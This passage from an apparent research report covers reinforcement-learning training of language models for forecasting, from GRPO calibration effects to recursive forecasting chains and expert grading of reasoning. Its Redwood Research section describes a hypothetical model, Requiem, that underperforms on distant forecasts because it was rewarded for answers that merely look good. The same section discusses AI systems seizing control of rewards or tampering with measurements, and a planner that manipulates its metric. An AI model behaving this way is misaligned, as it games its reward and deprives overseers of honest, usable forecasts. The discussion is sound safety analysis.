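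3. Have the model answer several times. Chance plays a part in how it generates text, so the reasoning and the final probability vary.
4. Score each answer against the outcome.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the text of the better answers more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model to determine the outcomes from later news. That model never saw the forecasts, so a forecast can't earn a better score by sounding convincing, though the model's mistakes still add noise to the scores.

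The usual method for the last step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If a model gives n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A common reward is the negative Brier score, so better forecasts receive higher rewards.

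Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about March: 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%.

| Answer | Reward if yes | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.215 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.135 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.415 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

If the port passed 90,000, the average reward is −0.225, so the 90% answer has an advantage of −0.01 + 0.225, or 0.215. Training reinforces that answer the most, even though 70% may have been the better forecast, because the reward from a single outcome depends partly on luck. Over many similar questions, of which 70% resolve yes, training reinforces the 70% answer the most.

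The advantage applies to every fragment of an answer, including the reasoning. If the 90% answer only extended last year's trend, this update makes that kind of reasoning more likely too. GRPO limits the effect of one lucky outcome by not pushing a fragment's probability any further once it has changed by about 20%.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes forecasts overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% equally often. If the event happens, the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.014. If it doesn't, the standard deviation is 0.098, about seven times as large, because the most confident answers lose much more than the others. These rare, large losses should discourage overconfidence, but the division shrinks them to the size of the frequent,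 small gains.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out in *ALPHABET* that, in large groups, the division shifts the best answer from the true chance of each outcome, q, to a value proportional to q/σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards if that outcome occurs. In the example, the odds become 0.9/0.014 to 0.1/0.098, so training pushes the model towards 98% instead of 90%.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, including one that gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, though the model sometimes switched to Chinese or wrote gibberish until they penalized this. Most later teams have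 also left the division out.

### Horizons of days and weeks

Turtel and colleagues used about 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and at least 90,000 program-generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before it was due to close and supplied headlines from before that date. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 1,265 later questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price. To reach 0.190, they trained with ReMax, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average, and averaged seven forecasts. A version trained only on the Polymarket questions scored 0.199.

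*Future-as-Label* reports a larger gain from only 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size scored 0.211 without this training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original Qwen3-32B gave 0.239, so the gain didn't come from reducing random variation. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, and some test questions date from before its release in April 2025. But the original Qwen3-32B did hardly better than answering 50% every time, so it had probably memorized few of the outcomes.

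Both of those studies used yes-or-no questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into short-answer questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They trained OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B, on 52,183 of these questions, along with news extracts that stopped a month before each outcome. The model had to give an answer and a probability that the answer was right. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it did better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on a version of the Brier score. Before filtering, more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

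Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes similar training for GPT-OSS-120B, with about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put it slightly above the best general models tested. Without background research and special forecasting tools, training added only three points.

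In all of these studies the evidence was fixed before training began, but in *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for it. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions means little, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because they had left out those that were nearly settled according to the market price, but the market price still scored 0.189. The improvement in calibration is more convincing. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

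Ye and colleagues also let their model, GLM-4.5-Air, search for news. It forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. Many of these questions had several possible answers, so the score runs from 0 to 2, and spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771.

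| Study | Training questions | Time from forecast to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | About 100,000 | Not given in days |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | Days to several weeks |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 | News stops a month before the outcome |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | Under two years |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | Median of 8 days in training, 10 in validation and 6 in the final test |

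The horizon of the city's question about 2056 is more than 120 times the longest in *Do Your Own Research* and more than 1,000 times the median in Ye and colleagues' training.

### Skills that might carry over

Calibration seems the most likely benefit of this training to carry over to long-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found that training OpenForecaster on forecasts also improved its calibration on tests of factual knowledge and science, which involve no forecasting. If a model becomes less overconfident in general, its forecasts for 2056 should improve too.

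But a model can improve its score by learning to be cautious in general, without learning to reason about distant dates. The collapsed answer extended the present trend and gave the port a 90% chance of passing two million containers. If the true chance is 45%, that answer has an expected Brier score of 0.45. A model that had learned to move every confident forecast towards the middle might say 70%, which would improve the expected score to 0.31. But it would make the same correction to a forecast for next month, and a simple formula could do this without any training.

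Use of base rates might carry over too. Ye and colleagues tested this indirectly by collecting the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then giving the same articles to both. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06 with these articles and by 0.035 with none. Some of what it learned therefore doesn't depend on fresh news, and may be a better sense of how often a given kind of event happens. But it learned how often such events happen within a few days or weeks.

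A third possibility is discipline in handling evidence. After training, Afifi and colleagues' model attempted 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8, and relied more on what it had already found. That could help with a question about 2056, for which this week's shipping headlines are mostly a distraction, but it could also hurt. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, the model made about a third fewer calls to its research tools. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their main test, though it improved on another. A model forecasting for 2056 needs thirty-year histories of comparable ports. Training gave these models little reason to look for them, and the archive that Ye and colleagues' model searched in training held only a year of news.

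### What a short-range reward can't teach

Over a few weeks, most things stay as they are, and a model can earn good rewards by expecting that. On the test that Thinking Machines describes, someone who answered 18.8% to every question would have scored 22.3, almost half of the trained model's 45.8. (In the previous tournament, 18.8% of such questions had turned out yes.)

A model can earn a good reward with a badly outdated picture of the world. Afifi and colleagues report one test in which their trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. In its notes, the model treated the 2024 American election as still to come. It answered 20%, and the question resolved no, which gave the forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Training would usually reinforce an answer like that, but the same mistake about the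 present could ruin a forecast thirty years ahead.

Slow causes are even harder to learn about from questions that resolve quickly. Suppose a port has a 1% chance of losing its main shipping line in any eight-week period. If a model forecasts 0.2%, its expected Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.002)², or 0.000064, so the error hardly affects the reward in training. It would take about 2,500 independent questions about such risks before the better forecast had a reliable lead. But if the risk stays constant, the error grows to 54 percentage points over thirty years, because 1% every eight weeks compounds to 86% and 0.2% compounds to 32%.

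The logarithmic score, which *Future-as-Label* used as its reward, penalizes this error more, by about 0.008 on average. Thinking Machines reports that the Brier score made training more stable, so developers may have to give up some sensitivity to rare events.

Container shipping is another example of this problem. A model asked every month in 1958 whether most of New York's cargo would travel in containers eight weeks later should have answered almost 0% every time. Training on those questions would have rewarded it for ignoring containers and would not have prepared it for a question about 1970.

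The forecasting tools in the Thinking Machines post offer a partial solution to this. The model describes several ways an event could happen and gives a spread of dates for each, and a program calculates the probability of the event by any date. One forecast therefore gives consistent probabilities for next month, 2031 and 2056. But training scores only the probability for the date in the question. Two forecasts that give an event a 5% chance within sixty days earn the same reward, even if their probabilities for 2056 are very different. One might assume a steady risk, which makes the event almost certain by 2056, while the other assumes a single dangerous moment next month and no risk after it, which leaves the chance at 5%.

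Developers might add long-dated questions to the training set, but these would provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose they collected 5,000 questions that all ran from 2016 to 2026. The pandemic, the wars and the growth of AI affected many of the outcomes. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.02, the set would carry about as much information as 50 independent questions (5,000/(1 + 4,999 × 0.02)). A model could do well on these questions by learning a few facts about that decade.

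Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list noisy and sparse outcomes among the main obstacles to training forecasters, even at short range. Rewarding a model before the outcome is known can reduce the noise. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training first on market prices, which were steadier but introduced the market's biases, and then on real outcomes. The port question has no market price to use in that first stage.

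### The closest tests so far

No published study seems to have trained a language model on short-range questions and then measured its accuracy on much longer-range ones, though a few results come close enough to be relevant.

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on the questions that Paleka and colleagues had written to resolve by 2028. Since the outcomes weren't known, they checked only whether answers to related questions were consistent. The results, at a horizon of about three years, were modest and mixed. Inconsistency fell by 15% on a measure based on the profit a bettor could guarantee from the inconsistent answers, and by 4% on a second measure. (Their main text gives 44% and 19%, but their detailed results and their post *OpenForecaster* give the lower figures.) On the same two measures, results for the check on conditional probabilities, which had tracked accuracy best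 in the original research, improved by 15% and 2%. Results for the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% got worse by 46% and 37%.

OpenForecaster also stayed more accurate than the untrained model in each month from May to August 2025, even as the accuracy of both fell. The training therefore remained useful for events further in time from the training questions. This doesn't show that the model could forecast further ahead, because the news extracts for every question still ran until a month before the outcome.

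Ye and colleagues found a pattern that looks more promising when they compared training on several forecast dates per event with training on one. The extra dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for forecasts more than 14 days ahead. This trend is a poor basis for predicting the gain at thirty years. Early forecasts have more room for improvement, since the answer is often obvious by the last few days, and the model trained on several dates had almost four times as many forecasting tasks to learn from. The result suggests that developers should train on the longest horizons they can, but it provides very little evidence about horizons left out of training.

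Other evidence, however, shows that a specialist model's lead at short horizons can disappear at longer ones. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on stock forecasts beat the general-purpose GLM-5.3 by 56.4 to 48.9 at short horizons but lost to it by 52.3 to 57.4 at long ones. The two models differ in much more than this training, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the reversal.

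Forecasting skill doesn't transfer easily even between question formats. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions of one type and tested them on another. Training on questions with short written answers raised the score on new questions of that type from −0.009 to 0.086, where higher is better, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on written answers alone also didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Since changing the format can erase most of the benefit, extending the forecast horizon from three weeks to thirty years might well erase it too.

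In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict how a physical or mathematical system will develop one step at a time, using each forecast to make the next. They proved that solutions learned on long horizons also work well at short ones, while solutions learned on short horizons give worse long-term predictions, and that long-horizon training is harder because small changes to the model have more erratic effects on its errors. The proof doesn't apply directly to language models, since a language model doesn't forecast 2056 by stepping through every week until then. The asymmetry is still a reason not to assume that skill at short-range forecasting will extend to long-range forecasting by itself.

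### Training a vintage model on later decades

A vintage model could get round the shortage of long-range outcomes. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on text from before 1931, so nearly a century of outcomes after its cutoff is already known. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests using history as a source of reliable examples for both training and testing. A developer could ask Talkie to forecast from 1931 what ports, cities and countries would look like in 1961, score its forecasts immediately, and reinforce the better ones.

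The model could learn what happened instead of how to forecast, because the rewards carry information about the future. After a few hundred rewards for predicting war and shortages in the 1940s, it can answer the next question about that decade from what amounts to memory. Turtel and colleagues report this problem with recent events. When their model goes through the same questions more than once, it "learns the future", as they put it, and becomes much worse on new ones. They therefore use each question only once, in order of date.

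Using each question only once doesn't stop a model from learning outcomes if many questions depend on the same events. This may have affected even the modern studies. OpenForecaster was trained on five passes through questions about January 2024 to April 2025, a period that the original Qwen3 mostly treated as the future. Part of its improvement on questions from the summer of 2025 could come from having learned facts about the training period, such as election results. Chandak and colleagues drew the test questions from different newspapers, but those newspapers cover the same events.

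Training on questions in date order is a bigger problem when the forecasts span decades. Once a model has been trained on the outcome of a 1931 question about 1961, it has information about 1961 and can't make an honest forecast from 1935. The next clean set of questions has to start in 1961 and end in 1991. The developer would first have to train the model on text from the intervening thirty years, and could then use a final set, from 1991 to 2021, as the test. Nine decades of history thus provide two rounds of training and one test. Those two rounds would cover the breakup of colonial empires and the mechanization of manual work. The model might learn to predict that big changes usually happen, which was true of the twentieth century but may be a poor guide to 2056.

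Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest drawing questions from a different source, events that appear in a model's training data but that it recalls poorly. The yearly traffic of several hundred small ports since 1950 might qualify. A developer could test a current model on the figures, keep the ports for which it did no better than a naive guess, and train it on thirty-year forecasts for those. This would supply many more partly independent outcomes than the century's major events. The model would still have learned that container shipping took over, so this training could help it estimate how a known change affects each port, but not judge whether an unknown change is coming. The city needs a model that can do both.

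### An experiment that would test transfer

An experiment could use the small models that already exist for each cutoff year since 2000 to measure directly how well training on short-range forecasts transfers to long-range ones. Researchers could train a model with a cutoff at the end of 2000 on questions from 2001 and 2002 that resolved within 90 days, using newspaper archives from the time. The model would then forecast from 1 January 2003, answering the same questions for dates three months, one year, three years, ten years and twenty years ahead.

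The comparison needs four versions of the model:

- the original model
- the original model with a statistical correction to its probabilities, fitted on the 90-day questions
- a version trained on the real outcomes
- a version trained on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled, so that it can learn only the answer format and the average rate of yes

If the trained version beats the original at twenty years but not the corrected one, the training has probably only made the model more cautious. If it beats all the others, some of the reasoning it learned has carried over. If it does worse than the original, it has learned habits that suit near dates. A tester should also compare the hazard rates implied by the ten-year and twenty-year answers with what happened, since a model could improve its overall score while still treating the two dates alike.

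Suppose the test has 2,000 questions in 100 groups of 20, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The test then provides as much information as about 417 independent questions. If the difference in Brier score between two versions typically varies by 0.15 from question to question, the experiment could reliably detect an average gain of about 0.015. Turtel and colleagues measured a gain of 0.025 at short range, so the experiment could show whether most of a gain that size persists at twenty years, but it couldn't rule out a smaller gain.

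A weakness of this design is that small models may be too poor at forecasting for training to bring out any skill. A laboratory could run a slower version with a current model by saving copies from before and after short-range training and recording both copies' forecasts for 2027, 2029 and 2036. The outcomes could not leak into the training data because they would not have happened yet. By 2029 the laboratory would know whether any advantage the trained copy had at three months had shrunk at three years, but the first long-range result would not come until 2036.

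Until someone runs such a test, the city has good reason to use a specially trained model for its near-term questions, such as whether the main shipping line will order by 2028 ships too deep for the channel. For questions about 2056, it should also ask an ordinary model, and check how each model's answers change with the date.

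## Rewarding forecasts whose outcomes come too late to train on

The city's question about its port won't have an outcome to train on until 2056. Developers could reward a forecast sooner by having a person or a program judge how good it looks. In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Arun describes how that could go wrong.

The post imagines a model called Requiem in 2032. Its developers trained it on real outcomes for questions that resolved within about a month, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best superforecasters. For more distant questions, they rewarded answers that another model judged good at the time. In August, Requiem gives an unusually polished forecast of November's election. By October, several of its long-range forecasts have gone wrong, even on intermediate points that it could probably have got right, given its short-range record.

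Requiem can do better, but its training never rewarded it for doing so. Arun's proposal is meant for models that mainly pursue rewards that come soon after they answer. It wouldn't help with a model that mainly tries to please the user, or supply knowledge that a model lacks about ports.

### A chain of short forecasts

Recursive forecasting replaces one distant forecast with a chain of near ones, in which the model predicts its own next forecast. For the election, it works like this:

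1. On 7 August, the developers ask what the model will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will say on 7 October, and score the August answer against this one.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and score the September answer against this one.
4. On 7 November, they score the October answer against the result.

With yearly links, the port would need thirty forecasts, from 2026 to 2055. Only the last would be scored against the traffic in 2056.

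This should teach the model to predict what happens to the port, not just its own later forecasts. In 2055, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its honest probability. In 2054, it does so by giving the average of the forecasts it might make in 2055, because the average is the best prediction under a squared-error score such as the Brier score. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

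Suppose the main shipping line will announce in 2027 whether it is staying for good. In the earlier example, the port had a 55% chance of passing two million containers if the line stayed and 10% if it left, and the line had a 25% chance of leaving. In 2026, the model should therefore expect its next forecast to average 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 44%, which is also its honest forecast for 2056. An honest forecast gets the highest expected reward at every link in the chain, provided the model expects its later forecasts to be honest too.

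The scheme closely resembles temporal difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that use later estimates to correct earlier ones. The correction follows the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

in which V is the estimated value of a situation, s is the situation now, s′ is the one after it, r is any reward that arrives in between, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount on later rewards. For the port, V(s) is the 2026 forecast and V(s′) is the 2027 forecast. No outcome arrives between them, so r is 0. If the line stays and the forecast rises from 44% to 55%, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the earlier estimate to 0.44 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.44), or 45.1%. The discount γ has to be 1. At 0.97 a year, thirty links would shrink a 44% chance to 18% for no good reason.

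Temporal difference learning makes a model better at predicting, but Arun mainly wants to give models a reason to use the predictive ability they already have. Arun hopes the scheme might work fairly well even before any training, once the developers explain it to the model.

### Why a forecast shouldn't drift

A forecaster who expects to say 50% next year already has a reason to say 50% now. A sound forecast will change as news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the forecast itself. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

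The rule is easy to misapply to events that can happen at any time. Suppose the port has a 28% chance of losing half its traffic by 2056, at a constant hazard rate. If the loss doesn't happen in the first year, the forecast should fall to 27.2%, because there is one less year in which it could happen. The loss has a 1.1% chance of happening that year, which would raise the forecast to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts still average 28%. A tester who looked only at the questions still open would see a steady decline and wrongly blame the model.

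He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test. They fitted the line

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × starting forecast + error

across many questions. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and for a sound forecaster it should be zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall, as happens when someone argues themselves deeper into a first opinion.

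They tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about academic papers. GPT-4o rated the confidence expressed at each reasoning step. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasting, so a forecast that started ten points higher rose by about 0.4 points more at each step. Combinations with more drift had worse Brier scores. When a model debated a copy of itself, its forecasts showed no significant drift.

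He et al. measured drift within a single piece of reasoning, without new evidence. To test for drift over time, the city could ask a model the same few hundred questions every year, including those that have resolved. It should look at the average change in forecasts as well as the slope of that change against the earlier forecast, because a model that raises every forecast by one point has a slope of zero. It should also average several answers on each date, because an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one, and this random variation would otherwise push the slope below zero.

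Detecting a small drift takes many questions. If news about the port arrives evenly over thirty years, an honest forecast that starts at 44% typically moves by about nine percentage points a year (√(0.44 × 0.56/30)). A drift of one point a year would therefore take about 324 independent questions to reach two standard errors ((2 × 9)²).

### How one point becomes thirty

Small biases matter because they can add up along the chain. Suppose a model has a slight preference for higher answers, and knows that it will still have it next year. Following a footnote in Arun's post, suppose it chooses its answer p to maximise

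−E[(p − f)²] + bp,

where f is its next forecast, E means the expected value and b is the strength of the preference. The first term is the Brier reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(p − E[f]) + b = 0, so

p = E[f] + b/2.

If b is 0.02, each answer is one percentage point higher than the forecast the model expects to give next. If its honest probability is 44%, it answers 45% in 2055. In 2054 it expects to answer 45% the next year, so it answers 46%. These one-point increases add up over the thirty links, and it answers 74% in 2026. If the developers had scored its 2026 answer directly against the outcome, the same preference would have led it to answer 45%.

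Brier scoring does little to discourage this. Each link adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the model's expected penalty, for a total of 0.003 over the whole chain. A single direct forecast that was thirty percentage points too high would add 0.09.

Arun notes that under a logarithmic score the bias compounds exponentially instead. For rare events it can still be smaller than under the Brier score, because the shift at each link is b × p(1 − p), which shrinks along with the probability. Over thirty links, a preference that adds one percentage point to a 50% forecast would turn a 1% chance into about 3.3% under the logarithmic score and 31% under the Brier score.

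Some errors carry over to earlier forecasts without compounding. If the model knows little about ports, its last forecast will be poor, and the earlier ones will include that error once. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes a related trade-off in models that predict how an environment changes. Chaining one-step predictions amplifies their errors. Predicting the end point directly avoids this but is harder to learn.

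Training can correct the bias, because each forecast is on average a point higher than the next one in the chain, and the update lowers it. Suppose each round of training removes a tenth of the remaining bias. After twenty rounds, about 12% of the bias remains, and the error over thirty links has fallen from thirty points to fewer than four. But with yearly links, twenty rounds take twenty years. With weekly links they would take only twenty weeks, but there would be more than 1,500 links before 2056, and a bias of one point per link would raise a 44% forecast to 100% after 56 links. A developer would probably have to remove the bias using chains that end within months, then hope the correction carries over to longer ones.

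A mistake that stays the same from year to year is harder to correct, because the links reward forecasts for agreeing with one another. If the model wrongly believes until 2055 that the line can never leave, every link but the last will earn a good score, and only the outcome can show that the forecasts were wrong.

### What could break the chain

The scheme therefore depends on a final outcome that nobody can fake. Arun worries that AI systems could take control of the rewards or tamper with the measurements behind them. If a model predicts that this will happen before 2056, it will earn the most reward by forecasting what those systems will reward. So Arun recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before developers could lose control of AI, which may rule out thirty-year forecasts.

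The forecast must also have little effect on the event. Arun imagines AI companies asking a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious. The system predicts that they'll speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true. Suppose the port city's forecasts have a similar effect. If the city publishes a 10% chance of losing its main line, other businesses invest in the port and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 95%, those businesses leave and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the reward favours the forecast that drives businesses away. Keeping the forecasts secret would prevent this, but then the city couldn't act on them.

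Acting on the forecasts could also cause trouble if the city trained a planning model to produce whatever plan got the best forecast. That model could learn to manipulate the traffic count instead of improving the port. Arun expects recursive forecasts to be much less reliable when someone uses them as a target.

The model also has to believe that the developers will carry out the scheme. If it suspects that it is being tested and that nobody will compare its forecasts with the outcomes, it has a reason to go back to writing whatever looks good now. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to models.

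That is difficult over thirty years. Arun's example lasts three months, and one model could make every forecast in it. A model released in 2026 will probably be out of use long before 2056, so it would have to predict the forecasts of successors that nobody has designed yet. A successor with different biases would be hard to predict, though better successors aren't a problem in themselves, since they are more likely to be right. The company might also close or abandon the scheme. Yearly links may also be too long for the kind of model the scheme is meant for. If a model responds only to rewards that arrive within a month, the chain to 2056 needs about 360 links.

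A reader of Arun's post on the forum LessWrong suggested that developers instead train on events after a model's cutoff whose outcomes they already know, as Turtel and colleagues did. This is easier for horizons of up to a few years, but it can't provide a thirty-year outcome for a current model.

Recursive forecasting is still a proposal. The post reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published one since. The "recursive" forecasting system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) doesn't test Arun's idea, because it trains on news events as they resolve and uses its failures to generate harder questions.

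A first test could take about three months. Researchers could train three copies of a model on questions that resolve in twelve weeks, rewarding the first for how good its answers look, the second through weekly links, and the third only when the outcomes arrive. The scheme would pass the test at twelve weeks if the second copy's twelve-week forecasts on new questions were nearly as accurate as the third's and clearly better than the first's. The researchers could then add a known bias and measure whether it grows with the number of links.

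### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Human forecasters have the same problem, since few will work hard for a prize that arrives in thirty years. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. If each group expects the other to research the question carefully, its best strategy is to do the same.

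They tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, for the end of the same month. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters. A control group was given prizes by random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used people's whole ranges, the group rewarded for outcomes did slightly but significantly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

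This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to match experts, but it doesn't show that two groups can keep each other honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the panel was competing to predict the real outcomes. For a question about 2056, neither group would have that incentive.

Karger and colleagues then had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of American Covid deaths under different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But in August 2020 their combined median forecast for that year's deaths was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, seven of nineteen forecasters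 said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

Karger and colleagues explain how forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an inaccurate answer. In their example, three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could do serious modelling and all answer 500 million, do a quick search and all answer 100 million, or do nothing and all answer zero. Once they expect one of these answers from each other, nobody gains by changing theirs. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious.

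The danger is probably greater for language models, which are trained on much of the same text. If the city had two models predict each other's forecasts for 2056, the easiest answer to agree on would be that traffic keeps growing by 3% a year, so the method could reward the near-term extrapolation the city wants to avoid. A model that had found an obscure report about the shipping line's plans would also score higher by ignoring the report if it predicted that the other model had missed it.

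This can happen in practice. The 2024 review describes an experiment on a simpler version of the idea. Participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while those paid a fixed fee were more truthful. That game made coordination unusually easy and honest answers took no effort, so a real forecasting tournament might go better. The review also discusses a study that aimed to test such methods for long-term forecasting, but its participants did worse than random guessing.

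*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market closer to Arun's chain. Forecasters report one at a time, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market may close at random after any of them. The organisers then pay the last few forecasters a flat fee and the rest according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final report. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody has moved the forecast, so the payments for moving it are zero.

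There is a proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But the proof assumes fully rational forecasters who start from the same beliefs and whose evidence is independent once the outcome is given. Thirty copies of one model would badly violate the last assumption, because a mistake in their shared training would affect them all.

### Early indicators

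A developer could instead reward forecasts of a nearer event that bears on the distant question. One example is the one suggested earlier, whether the main line will order ships by 2028 that are too deep for the channel. Suppose the line has a 25% chance of leaving by 2056, and that its chance of ordering such ships is 60% if it will leave and 20% if it will stay. The chance of an order is then 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 30%. An order would raise the chance of leaving to 50%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 14%.

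In 2028 the developer can score the 30%, but nobody can yet score the 60% and the 20%, which determine what the order means for 2056. A model could become excellent at forecasting ship orders while being wrong about why lines leave ports. If everyone agrees that deep ships are the main danger, models that share this view will also earn more reward, whether or not it is right.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest choosing indicators partly by having top forecasters predict one another's judgements of which questions are most informative. This again risks rewarding agreement. They acknowledge that the gains from their methods might be limited to the next one to five years.

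The best available test of early indicators is discouraging so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk with the same people's forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on the early questions gave little reason to prefer one view of the long-term risks over another. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, so these questions may have been a poor test of skill. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

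### Grading the reasoning

Expert grading needs no outcome, which makes it the easiest method to apply to forecasts about 2056. It is also the method closest to the mistake Requiem's developers made. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested how well it works on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters had rated one another's explanations using a checklist of good practice, without seeing the probabilities. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, but 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length, which was itself almost unrelated to accuracy.

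Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each explanation for sixty patterns, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. On the same forecasts, the combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, and it was better at identifying poor forecasts than at picking out the best. Human ratings did much better when averaged over many explanations by the same person, though their correlation of 0.40 was still below the 0.50 for the model's scores. In a separate set of forecasts, human ratings and the model's scores were about equally good at judging individual forecasts. So the evidence against human graders is weaker than it appears from the figure of 0.07, but a developer who trained a model on their ratings would probably get longer answers.

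Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) have already trained a model this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes at each stage of the trained model's research, without knowing the outcome. Serious faults, such as invented facts, received a score of −1. The training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 questions from Polymarket. Training with GRPO, a different algorithm, produced smaller gains, and the Polymarket score barely changed, at 0.160.

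This is the most encouraging result for any of these methods on language models, though all the questions resolved quickly. The researchers also checked 150 forecasts by leading models for faulty reasoning, and found that the faulty ones predicted the right outcome about as often as the rest. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning, but the finding could also mean that the faults they looked for don't matter much for accuracy.

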